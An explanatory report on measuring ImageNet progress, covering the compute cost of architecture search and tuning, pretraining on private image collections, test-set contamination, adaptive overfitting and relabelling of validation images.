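DARTS beat random choice with shared parameters by 0.09 percentage points. Six independent runs of that random method gave average errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, so luck could account for the gap. *Rethinking Performance Estimation in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports a lower error of 2.55% from 100 random designs, using 108 GPU-days. That matches AmoebaNet-B with about a thirtieth of the compute, although the sets of possible designs may differ.

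In large searches, guided methods do somewhat better than random choice. Zoph and colleagues found that their controller's best design beat the best random one by more than a percentage point after 20 epochs of training, with equal compute. Real and colleagues found that both evolution and the controller beat random choice. But Zoph and colleagues also took how well random choice did as a sign that they had constructed the options well. Much of the credit for a network found by search therefore belongs to the people who chose the options. For example, the MnasNet team used MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, as their reference. For each block of layers, their program could add or remove one layer and make the layers a quarter wider or narrower.

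Hand-designed networks soon caught up with the first searched ones on ImageNet. The MnasNet paper compares networks small enough for phones.

| Network | Designed by | Multiply-adds per image (millions) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | search | 595 | 73.1% |
| NASNet-A | search | 564 | 74.0% |
| AmoebaNet-A | search | 555 | 74.5% |
| MobileNetV2 (1.4x) | hand | 585 | 74.7% |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2x) | hand | 597 | 75.4% |
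| MnasNet-A1 | search | 312 | 75.2% |
| MnasNet-A3 | search | 403 | 76.7% |

Searches that used thousands of GPU-days produced networks slightly worse than two hand-designed ones. MnasNet then nearly matched the better hand-designed network with about half the operations. Training recipes differ between the rows, so differences of a point or less may not come from the designs at all.

### Spreading the cost over later runs

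A search happens once, and any number of people can then train the network it found. If the search took S operations and people later train the network N times, the cost per trained network is

cost per network = final run + S ÷ N

The final training run to reach AlexNet's accuracy takes 6.0 × 10^15 operations for EfficientNet-b0 and 266 × 10^15 for AlexNet. *EfficientNet* (2019) describes a search modelled on MnasNet's, with a target of 400 million operations per image, so the estimate of 6 × 10^19 operations for MnasNet's search can also be used for EfficientNet's.

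| Later training runs (N) | Cost per network (10^15 operations) | Gain over AlexNet | Doubling time over 84 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,006 | 0.004x | none |
| 100 | 606 | 0.4x | none |
| 231 | 266 | 1x | none |
| 1,000 | 66 | 4x | 42 months |
| 10,000 | 12 | 22x | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 6.6 | 40x | 16 months |
| no limit | 6.0 | 44x | 15 months |

The advantage disappears if people train the network fewer than about 230 times, and only half of it remains at 10,000 runs. Both thresholds are proportional to S, so if MnasNet's search had taken 91,000 TPU-hours, the break-even point would be about 3,000 runs.

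The table is biased against EfficientNet because the 266 leaves out the compute AlexNet's developers used for their own trials. If those trials had used as much compute as 225 final runs, the two networks would have taken the same compute to develop, and EfficientNet would be ahead at every N.

Comparing EfficientNet-b0 with ShuffleNet v2, which people designed by hand, is a fairer test of the search. ShuffleNet v2 needed 10.8 × 10^15 operations to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0 needs 4.8 × 10^15 fewer per run, so it takes about 12,500 runs to save as much compute as the search used. This estimate again ignores the trials of ShuffleNet's designers. Ending the series with ShuffleNet v2 instead of EfficientNet-b0 barely changes the 16-month doubling time.

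The compute spent on search matters less when the final run is longer. EfficientNet-b1 needed 71 epochs to match ResNet-50, or about 1.9 × 10^17 operations by the usual formula. The same search used as much compute as about 300 of those runs, compared with 10,000 of the short ones. But EfficientNet-b1 is a scaled-up b0, and the scaling took its own search, which the EfficientNet paper describes as a small grid search. *ScaleNet* estimates that this search took 1,714 TPU-days, or about 10,000 runs at its rate of a sixth of a TPU-day each. That is hard to reconcile with a small grid, and the estimate is probably too high.

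A search can also save compute at inference. MnasNet-A1 needs 273 million fewer multiply-adds per image than MobileNetV2 (1.4x) and is half a point more accurate. At that rate, the savings match the compute of a 6 × 10^19-operation search after about 220 billion images, or 2,200 images on each of 100 million phones. That is a small number for a company whose software runs on most of the world's phones, which helps explain why Google ran such searches.

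The right value of N depends on the question. An estimate of how much compute a newcomer needs today to match an old result can ignore the search, because the design is already published, so 44x is the correct figure. All of S and every failed search should be counted when estimating the total compute the field used to get there.

### Tuning

Ordinary tuning works the same way on a smaller scale. Before a final run, researchers try several learning rates and other settings and keep the best. Hernandez and Brown tested three starting learning rates and three total reductions in that rate on a small ResNet, and found that the settings suggested by PyTorch's developers did best. Their count of training compute excludes these runs and any tuning that produced the suggested settings.

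Tuning changes the ratio between two networks' compute only if they take different numbers of trials, and published results seldom include enough detail to compare those numbers. Li and Talwalkar are unusually open about their trials. Their 9.7 GPU-days for random search with weight sharing covers only the last of five versions of the method. They had also trained four finalists in full for each of the other four versions. That training took about 24 GPU-days by their own figures.

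AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, limits how much tuning each entry may do. In the category that Distributed Shampoo won, an entry may try five hyperparameter settings on each task. Its score depends on the fastest of the five runs, so the published time can leave out most of the compute. The other category allows no tuning by hand, and a version of Adam that needs no learning-rate schedule won it. An algorithm from the first category could look faster than one from the second but use more compute in total.

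Counting only final training runs can also understate progress. Hernandez and Brown note that some methods make tuning easier because they train stably and give good results over a wider range of settings. Batch normalisation is the most likely example, because they suspected that their ShuffleNet would have needed careful initialisation to learn without it. Suppose an old method needs 50 trial runs before its final run, a new one needs five, and their final runs use the same amount of compute. Counting only final runs would show no progress, although the new method cuts the total from 51 runs to six.

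Nobody has measured the net effect of the two biases on ImageNet. Architecture search affects only the last step in Hernandez and Brown's series, a 1.8-fold gain, while easier tuning would have helped nearly every network after 2015. On balance, leaving out development compute may well understate progress in that series.

### Experiments in a large laboratory

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of that money went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments and unreleased models. The estimate is weak evidence about image classification because it draws partly on press reports and concerns a company that mainly builds language models.

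Compute spent on development affects the estimated doubling time of efficiency only if its ratio to the compute used in the final training run changes. If development always took five times as much compute as the final run, including it would leave the ratio between old and new networks the same. Had that multiple grown tenfold between 2012 and 2019, the 44-fold efficiency gain would shrink to 4.4-fold and the doubling time would lengthen from 15 months to 39. An estimate of the multiple for a single year can't show whether it changed. Economists also count development compute as an input when they compare efficiency gains with research effort.

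## Private image collections used for pretraining

From 2017, many of the best ImageNet scores came from networks first trained on much larger image collections, most of which only Google or Facebook could use. After this first stage, called pretraining, researchers replace the network's last layer with one for ImageNet's 1,000 categories and train the network a little more on ImageNet-1k, which is called fine-tuning. Pretraining uses most of the compute. For example, *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) pretrained its best network on about 12 billion images, counting repeats (40 passes through 300 million), and fine-tuned it on about 10 million, also counting repeats.

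### The collections

| Collection | Images | Labels | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.28 million | one of 1,000 categories, checked by people | yes |
| ImageNet-21k | 14.2 million | about 21,000 categories, checked by people | yes |
| JFT-300M (Google) | 300 million | 18,291 categories, assigned by a program | no |
| JFT-3B (Google) | about 3 billion | a larger version of JFT-300M | no |
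| Instagram (Facebook) | up to 3.5 billion | up to about 17,000 hashtags | no |
| LAION-5B | about 5.9 billion | captions from web pages | yes, as a list of links |

ImageNet-21k is the full ImageNet collection. Kolesnikov and colleagues wrote that most researchers had overlooked it, although it is more than ten times the size of ImageNet-1k.

JFT-300M is closely related to the data behind Google's image search. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) that a program labelled the images using web page text, links between pages and user behaviour. It started with more than a billion pairs of images and labels and kept 375 million. About a fifth of the remaining labels are still wrong, such as "tortoise" for some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses. The categories are also very uneven in size, with over two million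 images of flowers and 131 of train conductors.

*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues, 2018) labeled public Instagram photographs with the hashtags their users had attached. Mahajan and colleagues chose hashtags that matched nouns in WordNet and merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, but did little other cleaning. Hashtags are weak labels. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) notes that some, such as #repost, have nothing to do with the picture, and that users leave out many tags that would fit. Hashtag frequencies are also even more uneven than those of the JFT labels. In the set of 17,000 hashtags, #fineart occurs more than a million times as often as #shirtfront.

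These photographs are public on Instagram, but Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that other groups can't find out which ones the study used or download them in bulk. As a result, nobody outside Facebook could repeat the experiment. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) adds that the amount of label noise in the collection is unknown.

### More images for the same network

Sun and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-101 on JFT-300M, which has 234 times as many images as ImageNet-1k. Pretraining took two months on 50 GPUs. After fine-tuning, the network scored 79.2% on ImageNet, against 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet-1k alone. They think this gain understates the value of the extra images, because they chose their training settings from experience with a million images and had time for only four of about ten planned passes through the data.

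They also pretrained on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. On two other tasks, finding objects in a photograph and labelling every pixel, performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. For ImageNet accuracy, they report only the two end points.

Mahajan and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. They pretrained networks on 3.5 million to 3.5 billion Instagram images, then trained only a new last layer on ImageNet-1k. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, and the slope was steeper for larger networks. The curve began to flatten between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images, even on versions of the test with 5,000 and 9,000 categories, where accuracy was far below the maximum.

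A large ResNeXt-101 scored 84.2% after it was pretrained on 940 million Instagram images and the whole network was fine-tuned, compared with 79.6% without those images. With the same pretraining, a network that used 4.3 times as many operations per image reached 85.4%. Without the Instagram images, larger networks did not do meaningfully better than 79.6%.

Google's later experiments compare three collections. The first row of the table is a ResNet-152 with layers four times as wide, from Kolesnikov and colleagues. The other rows are Vision Transformers (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). A ViT cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes words. In the model names, B, L and H stand for base, large and huge, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

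| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet-1k | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | Pretrained on JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, four times as wide | 81.3% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 80.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | not reported | 85.1% | 88.0% |

The base Transformers gained little from the increase to 300 million images, and one lost half a point. The large model gained two points and the huge model three. Kolesnikov and colleagues saw the same pattern with ResNets. Their smallest network could do worse after pretraining on JFT-300M than on ImageNet-21k, and they note that someone who tried only that network might conclude that more data doesn't help.

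The benefit of extra images also depends on the test. ObjectNet consists of photographs of everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places. On the categories it shares with ImageNet, the wide ResNet-152 scored 36.0% after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, 47.0% with ImageNet-21k and 58.7% with JFT-300M. The gain from ImageNet-1k to JFT-300M was 23 points, compared with six on ImageNet itself. ImageNet scores alone therefore probably understate how much large collections improve general ability.

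### Images without labels

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used JFT-300M but ignored its labels. Their method has four steps.

1. Train a network, the teacher, on ImageNet-1k.
2. Use the teacher to label the JFT images.
3. Train a second network of the same size or larger, the student, on both sets of images, with distorted images and randomly disabled parts of the network to make the task harder.
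4. Make the student the new teacher and repeat.

"Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification" (2020) used part of JFT, Google's private collection of about 300 million images. It kept images that a small network could label with some confidence, up to 130,000 for each ImageNet category, and repeated images in categories that had too few. This gave 130 million training images, 81 million of them unique.

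After three rounds, the student scored 88.4%, compared with 85.0% for the best ordinary EfficientNet. Xie and colleagues attribute 0.5 points of the difference to a larger network and 2.9 to their training method. The student also beat the best network pretrained on Instagram images by two points, using about a fortieth as many different images and no hashtags.

The 2.9 points are hard to assign to a single input. The training procedure was new, so the gain could count as algorithmic, but the procedure also needs the extra images and more compute. In the last round, each batch contained 28 unlabelled images for every labelled one, so the student processed 29 times as many images as it would have in the same number of passes through ImageNet-1k alone.

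### Records with and without extra images

Most of the scores in the next table come from the lists of earlier results in Mahajan et al. and Xie et al. The last row uses Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for recent networks.

| Year | Best score without extra images | Best score with extra images | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 82.7% (SENet, NASNet-A) | 79.2% (ResNet-101, JFT-300M) | −3.5 |
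| 2018 | 84.3% (GPipe) | 85.4% (ResNeXt-101, Instagram) | 1.1 |
| 2019 | 85.5% (EfficientNet-L2) | 88.4% (Noisy Student, JFT-300M) | 2.9 |
| 2021–2022 | about 87% | about 91% (ViT-e) | about 4 |

ViT-H/14 raised the accuracy record for models trained with extra images to 88.55% in 2020. The best convolutional network from Smith and colleagues reached 90.4% in 2023, slightly below ViT-e.

The gap was negative in 2017 because Sun and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet while others had better designs. It then grew to about four points, less than the six points the wide ResNet-152 gained from JFT-300M and much less than the ten that ViT-L/16 gained. Groups without large collections chose networks and training recipes that suited 1.28 million images, so they lost less than the experiments on a single network suggest.

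A four-point gain from extra images is about 14% of the 27.6-point gap between AlexNet and ViT-e. In Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted equation, data accounts for nearly the same share of that gap, within its range of 12 to 28% for networks trained on larger collections. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the networks with extra images also used more compute than most competing networks.

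### What an image count leaves out

The fitted equation only counts images, so it values an image the same whether it has a careful label, a hashtag or no label. Mahajan and colleagues' results show that the labels can matter a lot. They pretrained the same network on 940 million images with 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories, and on 3.5 billion images with 17,000 general hashtags. After fine-tuning, both versions scored 84.2%, so matching the labels to the test was worth about as much as having 3.7 times as many images.

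The match mattered because ImageNet-1k was the target. On a version of the test with 9,000 categories, the network pretrained on more hashtags scored about seven points higher. How well a method for choosing labels appears to substitute for data can therefore depend heavily on the test.

Wrong labels seem to matter less than how often each hashtag appears in training. Mahajan and colleagues replaced some hashtags with random ones in a set of a billion images. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. Real mistakes are less random, so they may do more harm. Showing the model rare hashtags more often than they occur on Instagram raised accuracy by five to six points with the same images. That gain would appear as algorithmic progress in the fitted equation.

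The equation also gives the same images the same value for every network. It predicts that moving from ImageNet-1k to JFT-300M at fixed compute adds about three points for both Sun and colleagues' ResNet-101 and the wide ResNet-152. The measured gains were 1.7 and 6.2 points, respectively, but neither experiment held compute fixed.

Sun and colleagues processed about seven times as many images in pretraining as in their ImageNet-1k run, and Kolesnikov and colleagues about 100 times as many, because larger datasets required longer training. The standard ImageNet-1k schedule processes roughly 100 million images. When Kolesnikov and colleagues processed the same number from ImageNet-21k, about seven passes through the dataset, the network did worse on ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet-1k. The larger dataset helped only when they trained for three to ten times as long. On JFT-300M, a network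 seemed to have made no progress after eight GPU-weeks of training but had clearly improved after eight GPU-months.

Adding compute without adding images can also fail. Bello and colleagues found that extra epochs lowered the accuracy of their ResNet-200. Suppose, for simplicity, that extra images alone add nothing, extra compute alone adds nothing, and the two together add four points. Whichever input is added second gets credit for all four points, so averaging over both orders gives each input two. This is a fair way to divide the credit, but a group with the images and no extra compute would still gain nothing.

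Dosovitskiy and colleagues' results make it possible to roughly separate the effects of compute and images for one network, ViT-L/16. Doubling the compute by making 14 passes through JFT-300M instead of seven raised its accuracy from 86.3% to 87.1%, a gain of 0.8 points. In their main comparison, the same design scored 85.3% after pretraining on ImageNet-21k and 87.8% after pretraining on JFT-300M, which took three times the compute. If each doubling of compute adds 0.8 points, compute explains about 1.3 of the 2.5 points and the images the other 1.2. This probably overestimates compute's share, since more passes through the smaller collection would help less than more passes through JFT-300M.

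Differences in model design also make it harder to isolate the effect of the data. When pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, ViT-L/16 was almost five percentage points less accurate than the wide ResNet-152, although the two training recipes differed. When pretrained on JFT-300M, the two were about equally accurate, but ViT-L/16 took 680 core-days on Google's TPU-v3 chips and the ResNet took 9,900. Part of that difference came from the training schedule and other settings. In a more controlled comparison, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that Transformers needed between a quarter and half as much compute as ResNets to reach the same accuracy.

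Dosovitskiy and colleagues also pretrained on random subsets of JFT-300M, using the same settings for each. A small Transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed on nine million images, but better on 90 million or more. The Transformer could therefore look like a step backwards or a saving in compute, depending on the size of the collections a study covered. The researchers attribute the difference to the convolutional network's built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related, which helps when images are scarce, whereas a Transformer has to learn this from examples.

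A better training recipe can partly make up for having fewer images. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained Vision Transformers on ImageNet-21k with more compute, stronger augmentation and more regularisation. These networks matched or beat their counterparts trained on JFT-300M, which has about 20 times as many images. Steiner and colleagues estimate that the extra compute and improved recipe together had about the same effect as ten times the data. The value of additional images therefore depends on the recipe, and a year of work on recipes changed how many images a Transformer needed.

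### Copies of test images

A collection of hundreds of millions of web images almost certainly contains some of ImageNet's validation images, since those also came from the web. A network pretrained on such a collection could therefore have been trained on images later used to test it, though usually with a different kind of label.

Sun and colleagues searched for near-copies by using a trained network to turn each image into a list of numbers and then comparing the lists. They found near-copies in JFT-300M for 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images (11%). Kolesnikov and colleagues found 6,470, which suggests that the total depends on how similar two images must be to qualify as near-copies. Mahajan and colleagues give an overlap of 1.78% for JFT-300M, but they seem to have taken the wrong figure from Sun and colleagues, who found that 890 validation images (1.78%) have near-copies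 in ImageNet-1k's own training set.

Both Google teams then recalculated accuracy without the affected test images.

| Pretraining set | Test images with near-copies | Accuracy on all test images | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (Kolesnikov and colleagues) | 879 | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-21k (Kolesnikov and colleagues) | 3,834 | 84.5% | 85.3% |
| JFT-300M (Kolesnikov and colleagues) | 6,470 | 87.8% | 87.9% |
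| JFT-300M (Sun and colleagues) | 5,536 | 79.2% | 79.3% |

Accuracy rose slightly in every row when the copied images were removed, so the copies did not inflate the scores. The first row implies that the network was right on only about a quarter of the 879 copied images, probably because the two copies often have different labels and the network had learned the training set's label. On the 6,470 images with copies in JFT-300M, the network was right about 87% of the time, almost exactly as often as on images without copies.

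This check can miss a smaller effect, because the network might have scored lower on those images if it hadn't seen copies of them. Removing the copies before training is a better test. Kolesnikov and colleagues did this for their main network, deleting fewer than 50,000 images from JFT-300M. The network scored 87.5%, against 87.8% when trained on the full collection. They don't consider the difference large, and some of it may come from chance variation between training runs. Even if overlap caused all of it, the difference is small beside the six-point gain from the larger collection. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also removed test images from their pretraining data, as did Xie and colleagues.

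Mahajan and colleagues needed a faster search for their 3.5 billion images. They compressed each image's list of numbers to 32 bytes, found the 128 closest matches for every test image, compared those more exactly, and had people look at the 21 nearest for each test image suspected of having a copy. The search found copies of 150 validation images, or 0.3%. In the worst case, where all 150 count as wrong answers, one network's score falls from 84.2% to 83.9%. For JFT-300M, the same rule would lower the score by up to 11 points, so it would be of little use.

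All these searches look for near-copies of single photographs, so they could miss a second picture from the same series or another view of the same unusual object.

### Results on public images

Researchers without access to the private collections can't replicate the results exactly, but they can check the main findings on public ones. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised the wide ResNet-152 from 81.3% to 85.4%, which shows that a large network can gain several points from more images. ViT-L/16 reached 85.3% with the same data, in a run that Dosovitskiy and colleagues estimated would take about 30 days on an eight-core cloud TPU. Steiner and colleagues showed that outsiders with enough compute could match at least some of the JFT-300M results using public images, but not that these would have been enough for the records above 90%.

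LAION-5B, released in 2022, is larger than any of the private collections in the table, but it pairs each image with a caption instead of a category. Networks trained on such pairs learn to match pictures with text, so they can classify ImageNet photographs by comparing them with the category names, without training on ImageNet labels. Scores obtained this way are not comparable with those in the table of records.

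DataComp, a public contest that began in 2023, is closer to a controlled experiment on data. It fixes the network, the training code and the amount of compute, and entrants choose which captioned web images to train on. A network trained on the organisers' own selection of 1.4 billion pairs was 3.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP, which had the same design and was trained with the same compute on a private collection of 400 million pairs. Part of the gain may come from the larger number of images and part from better selection, and the image counts alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

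## Fresh test sets and corrected labels

Studies that divide ImageNet progress among compute, data and algorithms all take the published scores as given. Nearly all of those scores come from the same 50,000 validation images, which researchers have used for over a decade both to choose between designs and to report the accuracy of the one they chose. Some of those images are also mislabeled. If either problem raised the scores of later networks more than those of earlier ones, part of the progress that the studies credit to these three factors is not real.

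### Thousands of models, one test set

A score on 50,000 images estimates how often a network would be right on all images of the same kind. For a network that is right 75.6% of the time, chance alone can move the score by about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. A group that tests many variants and keeps the best one tends to keep a lucky one, so the winning score overstates the network's accuracy. If each group starts from the last winner and repeats the process for years, the overstatement could grow large. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on test images as common practice.

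*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual statistical limits. If researchers fix k models before seeing any scores on n test images, the largest error among the k scores is on the order of √(log k ÷ n). If they choose each model based on earlier scores, the error can be as large as √(k ÷ n). The table applies both formulas to ImageNet's 50,000 images, ignoring constant factors.

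| Models tested | Error if fixed in advance | Worst case if chosen from earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 14 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 45 points |

Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on a test with 50,000 images and two classes. About half of them score above 50% by chance. If those 500 vote on each image, the vote scores about 53% on this test because it combines their small chance advantages, but it scores about 50% on any new test. Researchers who average the predictions of the networks that did best on a test set do something similar on a much smaller scale.

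### A second ImageNet test set

Testing old networks on new images is the direct way to look for overfitting. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new validation set, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

1. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and took only images from about the same period as ImageNet's.
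2. They showed Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 candidates for one category and asked them to select the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image.
3. They mixed original validation images into the grids, which told them how often workers selected those. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency.
4. For each category they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals', then removed any mistakes they noticed.

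This gave 10,000 images that no existing network could have adapted to. Recht and colleagues then ran 66 published classifiers on them.

| Classifier | Original validation set | New test set | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

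The typical drop was 11 to 14 points, far more than chance could explain, since sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which undoes roughly five years of progress in the annual contest. But the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

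Each point of accuracy gained on the old images went with an average gain of 1.11 points on the new ones (95% interval 1.07 to 1.19). Recht and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10, where the average gain was 1.69 points.

The slope is their main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Researchers had tuned later networks against the validation set for longer, so overfitting should have made those networks lose more accuracy on new images, but they lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could make the difference disappear by choosing easier ones. When they took the ten images in each category that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. Accuracy varied by 14 points between their hardest and easiest selections, about as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks after AlexNet.

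*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, instead interprets the drop in the same experiment as evidence that all the models had overfitted. A harder test set would also produce a drop, so the drop alone doesn't show overfitting. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, relies on the models' ranking instead. It argues that continuing to improve on the old images was close to the best way to do well on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concede that their experiment would not have detected the effect of reusing the test set if it had inflated every network's score by the same amount.

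### Noise in the workers' votes

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to the fourth step of the rebuilding, which was intended to make the two sets equally hard.

Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers would select an image. Suppose an original validation image and a new candidate from Flickr both get seven votes out of ten. Most Flickr candidates are poor matches for their category, so the Flickr image's true selection rate is probably below 70%. The validation image had already passed a similar vote during the construction of ImageNet, so its true rate is probably above 70%. Matching images by their votes therefore selects new images that are harder than their counterparts.

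Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins. If you flip each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times, a few will land heads every time and look the same as two-headed coins. Another ten flips would show the difference. In a simplified version of their model, about 71% of the images in a set built from ten votes per image are like ImageNet's, and 29% are like the unfiltered candidates. Forty votes per image would reduce the share that are like the unfiltered candidates to 9%.

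They then collected forty new votes for every image in the rebuilt set and for a subset of the originals. Workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, respectively. Reweighting the new images to match the originals, and correcting for the remaining noise in the forty votes, cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5.

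The correction also lowers the slope from 1.13 in their fit to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so it no longer clearly favours better networks. A gain of one point on the original images therefore corresponded to a gain of about one point on comparable new images, though the gain could have been as low as 0.92. This is weaker evidence against overfitting than Recht and colleagues had reported, but it still suggests that there is little overfitting of the kind that grows as researchers keep tuning.

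Nobody has fully explained the remaining 3.6 points. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of them, and so could a change in which images workers accept, because workers accepted the original images in two different periods but the new images in only one.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test for overfitting. It splits each competition's test set at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see while they compete, and a private part, whose scores decide the winner. Overfitting would make public scores higher than private ones, and because the split is random, differences in how the images were collected can't explain the gap.

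*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions. Of the 34 scored by accuracy, all but one had public and private scores that rose together almost one for one. In the exception, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Among the top 10% of submissions, public and private scores differed by about one point in two of the four largest competitions, and in one of those the private scores were higher. In many competitions the gaps between the two scores were larger than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it typically lowered accuracy by less than a point. The larger gaps came from tiny test sets, in one case 90 public examples, or from uneven splits.

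*MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI programs on Kaggle tasks, is a little less reassuring. It reports that submissions sometimes overfitted the public scores, so it uses the private ones. Kaggle competitions also last a much shorter time than ImageNet has been in use.

Several things may explain why the worst case in the first table didn't happen. One explanation, from Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015), is that a researcher who checks only whether a new model beats the best one so far learns much less about the test set than one who studies every score. Blum and Hardt designed a scoring system on this principle and used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest. The rankings came out very close to Kaggle's own, which is consistent with there having been little overfitting to prevent. Another possible explanation is that overfitting is harder on a test with many classes,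 and ImageNet has 1,000.

Mania and colleagues found that image classifiers are right and wrong on the same images much more often than their accuracies imply. If two networks were each right about three quarters of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 62% of images. Among the 66 classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested, the average for a pair was 85%. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%.

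A second network that answers almost as the first did gives its designers little new information about the test images, so they are less likely to select a network that scored well by luck. If similarity is ignored, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models fixed in advance before one of their scores is likely to be off by more than a percentage point. Accounting for similarity raises that number fourfold, and an extra assumption about how the models share mistakes raises it to around 100 million. That assumption is only approximately true, and the calculation is much harder when researchers choose models one after another. Models were also similar in an automated search, where twenty random designs from DARTS agreed with each other on 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images.

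### Wrong and missing labels

A fresh test set built by the same procedure as the original can't reveal faults in that procedure. ImageNet's makers asked workers only whether each photograph matched one proposed category, not what else it showed or whether another category fitted better. A photograph of a desk may therefore have the label "monitor", and a photograph of a school bus may have the label "passenger car". Some pairs of categories, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same.

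Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set. They used six networks to propose labels, about seven per image, and kept the original label wherever all the networks agreed with it. Five people judged each proposal for the other 24,889 images. Beyer and colleagues combined the answers using a statistical model that estimates each rater's reliability, which gave 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They dropped the other 3,163 images, which had no acceptable label. A network's answer counts as right if it matches any of an image's accepted labels.

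"Are We Done with ImageNet?" scored published networks on both the original and the corrected labels. Among the less accurate half of the networks, each point gained on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the more accurate half, it corresponded to only 0.51. Higher scores on the new labels leave less room for improvement, but this can't explain the whole decline. The best networks had about 11% error on the original labels and 9% on the new ones, so if both kinds of error shrank in proportion, each point gained on the original labels would still correspond to about 0.8 points on the new ones.

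Their explanation is that good networks learn the biases of the labelling procedure. More than three quarters of the images labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that named one of the correct objects at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. It had learned from the training images which of several correct labels the makers of ImageNet tend to use, which raises its score without making it better at recognising objects.

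Later relabelling found more errors. Four efforts up to 2021, including those of Beyer and colleagues and of Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, estimated that 11% to 22% of validation images have more than one valid label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and puts the share at 33.3%. For that paper, seven trained annotators relabelled the whole set with suggestions from several models, drawing a box around each object. The paper concludes that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that contain no object from any of the 1,000 categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which reports an earlier stage of this work on 625 categories, found that about 5% of images had no correct label.

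Volkov and colleagues scored ten recent models on both sets of labels. These are five of them.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The new scoring accepts any valid label, which should raise every model's score. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that can read images, gained the most. EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, gained almost nothing, so the corrections must have lowered its score about as much as the looser rule raised it.

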